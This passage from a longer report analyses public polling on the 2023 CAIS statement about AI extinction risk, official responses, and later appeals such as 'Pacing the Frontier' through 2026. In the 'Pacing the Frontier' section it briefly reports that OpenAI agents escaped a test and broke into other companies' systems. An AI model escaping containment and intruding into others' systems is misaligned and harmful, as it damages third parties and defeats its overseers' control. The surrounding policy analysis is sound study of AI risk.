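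Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Pause letter, so critics of extinction talk may want a more independent assessment. The paper does concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator worried about discrimination might make companies remove biased and toxic text from their training data. A regulator worried about losing control of AI might think this ineffective and have its inspectors test whether systems resist being shut down instead.

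## Does the public agree with the Statement?

The dispute over self-interest and distraction mostly involved researchers, executives and campaigners. The wider public was more receptive to the Statement. In the summer of 2023, most Americans agreed with it in each of three national polls that used its exact wording. But when pollsters asked what was most likely to cause human extinction, few Americans named AI and far more named nuclear war.

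### The polls that used the exact sentence

Rethink Priorities, a non-profit think tank, ran the earliest of these polls on 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after the Statement's release. It analysed answers from 2,407 American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. Asking about support instead of agreement gave similar estimates of 58% in support and 22% opposed. Because Prolific's users aren't a cross-section of the country, the researchers modelled how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, then weighted the results to match the US population.

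The polling company YouGov got a similar result from 2,000 people in a poll dated 5 June. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls, 25% strongly agreed, 30% somewhat agreed and 18% disagreed.

The highest national figure for agreement is 70%, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the institute from 18 to 21 July 2023. AI Impacts reports that 11% disagreed. The institute campaigns for caution about AI, and it presented some of its results generously. For example, it announced that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, but that figure includes the 33% of voters who were only "somewhat concerned".

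Dupont (2023) reported in *AI Safety* that 48% of British adults agreed with the Statement and 12% disagreed. His company, Public First, polled about 2,000 people in August 2023 and about 2,000 more in September.

The other two surveys took place at Harvard. For *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) surveyed 326 students in April 2024. They kept the answers of the 273 who passed an attention check, and about 40% of these students agreed with the Statement. Like some journalists, they strengthened the Statement's comparison in their summary, which says that extinction risk should have "the same urgency" as pandemics and nuclear war.

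Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a book talk on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Yudkowsky. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the talk. Agreement with the Statement rose from 93% to 96%.

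| Date | Who answered | Sample | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 June 2023 | US adults (Rethink Priorities) | 2,407 | 59% | 26% |
| 5 June 2023 | Americans (YouGov, listed by AI Impacts) | 2,000 | 55% | 18% |
| 18–21 July 2023 | US voters (AI Policy Institute) | 1,001 | 70% | 11% |
| August–September 2023 | UK adults (Dupont) | About 2,000 per wave | 48% | 12% |
| 18–24 April 2024 | Harvard undergraduates (Hirabayashi and colleagues) | 273 | About 40% | No exact figure |
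| 11 March 2026 | Audience at a Harvard book talk (Kestin and Soares) | 89 | 93% before, 96% after | No exact figure |

### Why the figures don't form a trend

These figures don't establish a trend in public support, although it appears to rise in July 2023, fall sharply by the following spring and rise sharply by 2026. Measuring a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of people at different times, and almost everything here changed from one survey to the next. The undergraduates were mostly much younger than the average American, and Rethink Priorities had already found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24. The 2026 audience had chosen to attend an evening event about why AI might kill everyone.

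The share of people who took no side also varied, from about 15% in Rethink Priorities' poll to 40% in Britain, perhaps because the pollsters offered different answer options or because the British were less sure. Britain looks less supportive than the United States when everyone polled is counted, but more supportive among people who took a side, 80% of whom agreed, compared with 69% in Rethink Priorities' poll.

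The 2026 study could in principle show change, since the same people answered twice. The share who agreed rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of only two people. Strength of agreement changed more, with the share who strongly agreed rising from 73% to 85%. The study had no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the argument may have felt some pressure to agree with it.

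### What agreement measures

The Statement combines two claims, that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing this risk should be a global priority, but a poll respondent can give only one answer to both. Lazar and colleagues accepted that recent progress may have made a future AI system more likely to wipe out humanity, but were not convinced that reducing this risk was a global priority. In a poll, they would have had to disagree with the Statement, and the pollster would have counted them with people who think the risk is zero.

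The word "mitigating" pushes answers the other way, toward agreement, because hardly anyone wants to leave a risk of extinction alone. Respondents could also agree without saying what they would give up for this priority, such as cheaper AI products or money for hospitals.

Many people also tend to agree with whatever sentence a pollster shows them, especially on subjects they have thought little about. AI Impacts lists a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 50% of 2,200 Americans agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. But in later polls that offered a choice of dangers, very few people picked AI as the greatest threat.

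An introduction to the question can also change the result. In April 2023 YouGov showed people a message in favour of a six-month pause on some AI development, and 69% then supported a pause. In a follow-up about a week later, with some of the questions changed, support was 58%. Telling people that Hinton and hundreds of other experts had signed the Statement would probably raise agreement too, but the poll would then partly measure trust in experts. Introductions can't explain the gap between the two Harvard surveys, because both used the bare sentence, though the undergraduates saw it last in a list of 16 statements, just after ones about economic inequality and AI surpassing humans.

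Agreement also shows little about how likely people think extinction is. Before the 2026 talk, 57% of the audience put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 40% or more if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Since 93% agreed with the Statement, at least 36% of the audience must have agreed with it while giving a lower probability.

The Harvard undergraduates who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree than those who hadn't. This is weak evidence against the idea that people worry about extinction because they don't understand the technology, though students who were already worried may have been more likely to choose such a class.

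### Why people disagreed

Rethink Priorities followed up its poll with *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. It recruited 1,101 new American respondents through Prolific, showed them the Statement, and asked each to write briefly why they agreed, disagreed or did neither. It then analysed the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted the comments into themes, and a second reviewed and recoded them. A comment could belong to several themes, and the researchers went by what people had written rather than what it might imply.

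| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
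| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

Rethink Priorities did not separately count people who objected only to ranking AI risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most of them are in the largest group, the 36% (about 123 people) who said other priorities mattered more. Some in this group accepted that AI carries risks, including one who called it "something worth considering the risks of but not to that extreme". But the group also includes people who were mainly worried about climate change, which the Statement doesn't mention, and people who thought AI was harmless for now.

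Those 123 people were about 11% of respondents. If only the comparison put them off, removing it would raise agreement by about 11 percentage points. The real gain would almost certainly be smaller, because many of them objected to making AI a priority at all. Removing the comparison could also lose the support of people who had agreed because of it.

Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may have taken "alongside" to mean that AI is just as important as nuclear war. One person wrote, "Not sure the risks are all equivalent." Headlines about AI being "on par" with nuclear war probably reinforced this reading.

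The people who said AI was not a threat yet had missed the lesson Hendrycks drew from COVID-19, which was to prepare early. Many seemed to think that if AI couldn't cause extinction now, there was no reason to worry about it now. One mentioned that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take down text messages reliably. The Statement mentions pandemics but doesn't explain the argument for early preparation.

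Among people who disagreed, 43.3% of younger people mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people. Rethink Priorities links this to climate change and social causes. However, it did not weight this sample to match the country's population, and it looked for differences between groups without predicting any in advance. People may have thought of their stated reasons afterwards, so answering an objection might not change anyone's mind.

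### AI in competition with other dangers

Far fewer people choose AI when they have to pick between dangers. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) asked Americans in April 2023 for the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war was the most common answer at 42%, while 8% chose a pandemic and 4% chose AI.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the answers of 1,128 US adult citizens to a similar question in August 2025, this time with up to three choices of cause. Nuclear war again came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%), an asteroid (22%) and AI (16%). The 16% for AI is not directly comparable with the 4% in the earlier poll, where people could choose only one cause.

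Other pollsters found similar results. In March 2023, Public First asked Americans about seven dangers. Although 56% were worried about AI, it ranked sixth for worry and last as a possible cause of a breakdown in civilisation. Rethink Priorities found that the British public was much less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

These results are consistent with the majority support for the Statement, which calls for treating AI extinction risk as "a" priority, not the top one. But they suggest that most people would reject the "on par" version in the headlines.

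YouGov's 2025 results also support the guess on the effective altruism forum that naming climate change in the Statement would have divided American readers. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change as one of the most likely causes of extinction, compared with only 12% of Republicans. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to choose nuclear war (56% and 55%) and differed only a little on AI (12% and 18%). Pandemics, which the Statement does name, also divided the parties to some extent (35% and 19%).

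### Estimates of probability

Pollsters have also asked people how likely AI is to cause extinction, and the answers depend heavily on the format. In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was around 1%, and an estimated 13% of US adults would say there was no chance. Public First had asked about the next hundred years and offered six options. Its median was 1%, the third-lowest option.

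A list of small percentages makes small answers seem normal, while someone given a scale from 0 to 100 may choose a number like 20 to mean "unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute saw a similar effect when it switched between percentages and odds.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argues that people's real estimate for AI must be well below 15%, because they consider several other dangers more serious. That is plausible but not certain. Someone could sincerely give AI 15% and nuclear war 40%, or give the dangers figures that add up to more than 100%. Many people probably have no settled probability until a pollster asks for one.

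Agreement with the Statement is weak evidence that voters would reward a politician who acted on it. Rethink Priorities estimated that 68% of American adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. In Dupont's British poll, only 4% put regulating new technologies such as AI among the three issues on which politicians should do more, compared with 50% for hospital waiting lists. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that talking directly about extinction would get the public to demand action.

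### A two-version survey

None of the polls above shows whether the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war raised or lowered agreement, because every respondent saw the whole sentence. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't show this either, because they varied news headlines, not the Statement's wording. Rethink Priorities has proposed testing messages with and without a mention of other priorities.

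A simpler version of the experiment CAIS could have run on AI researchers would work for the public. It needs only two random groups, one that sees the Statement as published and one that sees it end at "a global priority". Neither group would learn who signed, and both would choose from the same answers, including "neither agree nor disagree" and "don't know". Any difference in agreement too large to be chance would then be due to the comparison.

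If about 59% agree with the full sentence, such a test would need roughly 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. With 500 in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about six points, so the test could easily miss a real effect of five points. The cost would still be modest. Rethink Priorities paid each person £0.60 for a survey of about four minutes, so at that rate 3,000 people would cost £1,800 before fees.

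The researcher should also ask both groups how worried they are about AI and how much they would spend on reducing the risk. Rethink Priorities points out that a person may reject the comparison without becoming less concerned about AI. The comparison may also lower agreement but make people take the danger more seriously, as the borrowed legitimacy explanation would predict.

An average could hide effects that cancel out. The comparison might win over older people who remember the Cold War and put off younger ones who think climate change is more urgent, leaving total agreement the same. To detect this, the researcher would have to decide in advance which groups to compare and recruit enough people in each.

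## Did governments and later appeals adopt the Statement's wording?

Hardly anyone in government adopted the Statement's wording in full. The main exception is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who quoted all 22 words in a speech in September 2023. Other officials mostly responded in their own words, and the organisers of two later appeals left out pandemics and nuclear war. Whether a government quoted the Statement also doesn't show whether it acted to reduce the danger.

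### Official responses in 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the Statement on Twitter but didn't make the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war himself. He wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." A week after the release, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* presented his reply as a sign that policymakers were paying attention, and added that he had stressed to AI companies the importance of "guardrails".

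Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, had laughed in the spring at a question about AI killing everyone. When asked about the Statement, she answered seriously that to seize AI's opportunities, "we must first mitigate its risks." The Statement also uses the verb "mitigate", but it is common in official language, and she did not use the word "extinction" or mention pandemics or nuclear war.

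CAIS contrasted her earlier laughter with the Biden administration's new plan for AI research. The plan calls for more work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. This phrase is close to the Statement's subject but contains no comparison with other dangers.

Von der Leyen (2023) adopted the wording most fully. On 13 September, in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she quoted the sentence word for word to the European Parliament and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She kept the word "alongside", which many headline writers changed to "on par". She then proposed work on guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

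For guardrails, she wanted the European Union to adopt its AI Act quickly. For governance, she proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for policymakers. The Statement she quoted mentions pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change. To guide innovation, she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models, even though she had quoted a warning about extinction from AI.

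The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, with Bengio as a co-chair, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Many people had called for one by then, so tracing the panel to a single speech would be hard to justify.

In November 2023 Sunak's government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The joint text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but doesn't mention extinction, pandemics or nuclear war. It names biotechnology as a field in which AI might do damage.

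The declaration is more specific than the Statement in other ways. It describes two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and AI that escapes its makers' control, and places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of unusually powerful systems. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed it. They agreed to support a network of safety research and to meet again in 2024, but accepted no binding limits on AI.

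| Response | Quoted the Statement? | Made the comparison independently? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, May 2023 | Shared it | No | Hosted a summit five months later |
| Jean-Pierre, after the release | No | No | None announced in her reply |
| US research plan, May 2023 | No | No | Called for research on existential risk |
| Von der Leyen, September 2023 | Yes, in full | No | Urged adoption of the AI Act and proposed a scientific panel |
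| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | No | No | Joint research and further summits |

### Did the Statement cause any of this?

A reader of the newsletter might credit the Statement with influencing some government actions that came before it. The White House released its research plan on 23 May 2023, a week before the Statement. CAIS didn't claim to have inspired the plan, but discussed it just after Sunak's reply and concluded that the White House's attitude had "rapidly changed". Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, so he was already talking to them about safety. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021.

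Officials who became more worried in June 2023 could also have been reacting to GPT-4, the Pause letter, or Hinton's resignation and what Meyer called his "doom tour" of warnings about AI. These events helped CAIS collect signatures, so the Statement and the official responses may have had the same causes.

Finding "existential risk" in a later text doesn't show that the text borrowed from the Statement, because Bostrom had used the phrase in 2002. "Societal-scale risks" would be better evidence, since CAIS supplied that term, but the Bletchley Declaration doesn't contain it, and von der Leyen used it only when quoting the Statement.

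Her speech is still the best evidence that the Statement influenced what a leader said. She could have warned about AI without it, but the Statement was short enough for her to give the whole warning in a speech and credit it to hundreds of experts. The Pause letter, at 590 words, was too long for that. The speech is weaker evidence that the Statement influenced policy, since she had promised AI legislation before taking office.

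CAIS may also have had influence through the people involved in the Statement. Krueger was a research director on the founding team of Britain's AI safety institute in 2023, the same year he initiated the Statement, but his expertise could have got him the job without it. Interviewing the officials who drafted these speeches and plans would be more informative than comparing the wording further.

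Experts were not satisfied a year later. In May 2024, the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* announced a paper in Science on managing extreme risks from AI. Stuart Russell, who had signed the Statement, said the paper called for strict government regulation instead of voluntary codes written by industry. He complained that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies.

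### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short appeal, with a 30-word demand. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.

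The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* borrows wording from the preamble to the CAIS statement. Both preambles introduce a "succinct statement" meant to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who share a concern. The *Statement on Superintelligence* lists extinction last among concerns that begin with people becoming economically obsolete, and it doesn't mention pandemics or nuclear war.

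Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both this appeal and the 2023 Statement, but the mix of other signatories at launch was different. They included Apple's Steve Wozniak, who had signed the Pause letter but not the Statement, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs*). Evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI also signed.

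Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were not among the leading signatories. Their companies were among those that would have had to stop, so the demand lost the most support among the people it would have affected most. It did not deter the public, and the institute's page at one point showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from another organisation's petition.

Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, signed an appeal about AI that did not mention nuclear war. The appeal did not need a comparison with nuclear weapons to attract a prominent person from the disarmament movement.

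The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) welcomed the new appeal in its *AI Safety Newsletter*. CAIS described the 2023 Statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk and the Pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear timetable. It said the new appeal combined a consensus with a call for action, and called its signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. That description fits their politics and professions, but the group lacked the company heads whose signatures had made the 2023 list so surprising.

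Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had signed the Statement, also compared the three texts. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, he argued that the Pause letter had weakened the Statement, because opponents used the letter for years to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI. The letter could still have made the Statement easier to sign in May 2023, as the order of events suggests, and easier to dismiss later. Mowshowitz thought it would be interesting to ask the 2023 signatories to reaffirm the Statement, since many seemed to him less concerned than before.

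Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objected that the new appeal did not explain how a prohibition would work. He feared that enforcing it would require a global body with too much power. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can establish that they care about a goal before designing the policy. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners had called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice.

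Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He was worried by the condition that developers first show it to be safe, because he didn't see how existing research could continue under that condition. The drafters had probably included it to reassure moderates like him. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have stayed silent, but the exchange shows how hard it is to predict which clause will put off a potential signatory.

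### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of the leading AI companies published a third appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They warned of "a real risk" that AI progress would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow progress deliberately. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* observed that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

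On the day of publication, akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who had all signed the 2023 Statement. Ilya Sutskever, who had also signed the Statement, was on the list by 2 August, when Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324. Altman and Hassabis were not among the leading names, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request as companies.

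| | Statement, 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Extinction | Several in the preamble, including extinction | AI beyond human understanding or control |
| Comparison | Pandemics and nuclear war | None | None |
| Request | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Develop the means to slow AI progress |
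| Who should act | Not specified | Not specified | US government, with other countries |
| Early signatories | More than 350 | More than 1,000 | 1,134 |
| Leading 2023 signatories who joined | Not applicable | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Amodei, Sutskever, Schulman, Zaremba, Song, Dragan |

The 2023 signatories thus split between the later appeals, with the academics signing one and the company staff signing the other. This is partly because only employees of AI companies could sign "Pacing the Frontier", so the absence of Hinton and Bengio doesn't show what they think of it.

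Support inside the companies had grown greatly. The saved copy lists 533 people at Anthropic, up from about 15 on the 2023 Statement, 330 at OpenAI, up from about 30, and 191 at Google, up from about 60. Meta went from two signatories to 62, including the chief scientist of its AI division. But the companies had hired many more people in the meantime, and 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. An anonymous signature adds to the total but does less to create common knowledge, because colleagues can't see who signed.

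The rise also suggests that adding a demand doesn't always deter people in the industry from signing. This demand was addressed to the government and didn't require any company to stop anything. Ball, who worked at OpenAI by 2026, signed and explained that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it would be negligent.

The timing also helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into other companies' systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident rattled even Altman, who said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

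In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz praised the letter's drafting. He thought it had won more signatures by not spelling out the full threat, which let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to this. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent break-ins, while some signatories meant AI that wipes out humanity. He compared the opening line, that a better future "is not guaranteed", to an announcement that a bridge could greatly improve commutes, made by engineers who disagree about whether it will collapse.

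The Statement and "Pacing the Frontier" therefore attracted signatures in opposite ways. The 2023 Statement used the strongest word for the danger, "extinction", which Schneier had overlooked, but it asked for almost nothing. "Pacing the Frontier" made a definite request in 2026 and described the danger more mildly, without any such word.

Politicians soon took up the newer phrase. In a letter dated 4 September 2026 on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated initiatives "to pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They also asked the companies to act on the phrase, which is more than most officials did with the Statement in 2023.

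### The comparison in 2026

People still compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but usually to explain a mechanism or a remedy. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark described AI that improves itself as "digital gain of function research", a reference to experiments that make germs more dangerous. He also said that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the US president Jimmy Carter didn't trust each other but still made nuclear agreements because neither wanted a nuclear war. He expected the United States and China to share a similar interest in keeping control of AI.

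Over 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates used a different comparison in "We Must Act Now", which they signed in July 2026. They warned of a transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster, according to CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026). That comparison suits a warning about the economy, since the Industrial Revolution upended people's work without threatening human survival.

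On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", as quoted in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both men came close to the Statement's view of the danger but avoided its word "extinction". Altman also cautioned against "doomerism", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), and said OpenAI would follow a "middle path".

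In these reports, neither of them compared AI with pandemics or nuclear war. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes Amodei calling the governance of AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today". In one respect, this goes further than the 2023 Statement, whose signatories asked only for AI to be "a" priority.

His proposals had links to both pandemics and nuclear war. Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'* reports that he wanted countries to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which could start a pandemic. He also wanted countries to have common standards for testing AI systems, a system for notifying one another of incidents, and ways to verify one another's commitments, a problem that nuclear negotiators spent decades on.

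Governments were divided over the executives' warnings. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said "we cannot ignore them because they are right", and promised to make AI central to discussions at the G20 group of large economies when Britain leads it in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure. The day before, President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme to control" the technology.

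In *Rogue AI is already here* (March 2026), Krueger wished that "the world had listened in 2023" and concluded that it hadn't. He now wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling or eliminating the chips it depends on. Evitable, the non-profit he founded in 2025, still uses the Statement's language, describing its mission as confronting the "societal-scale risks of AI".

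His verdict is too harsh unless listening means treating AI as the world treats nuclear weapons, with inspections and binding limits, in which case it is about right. Von der Leyen quoted the warning, and Britain acted on it by setting up a safety institute that employed him. No government adopted the shutdown he proposed either, but the Statement never asked for one, and many of its signatories would not have signed a call for one.
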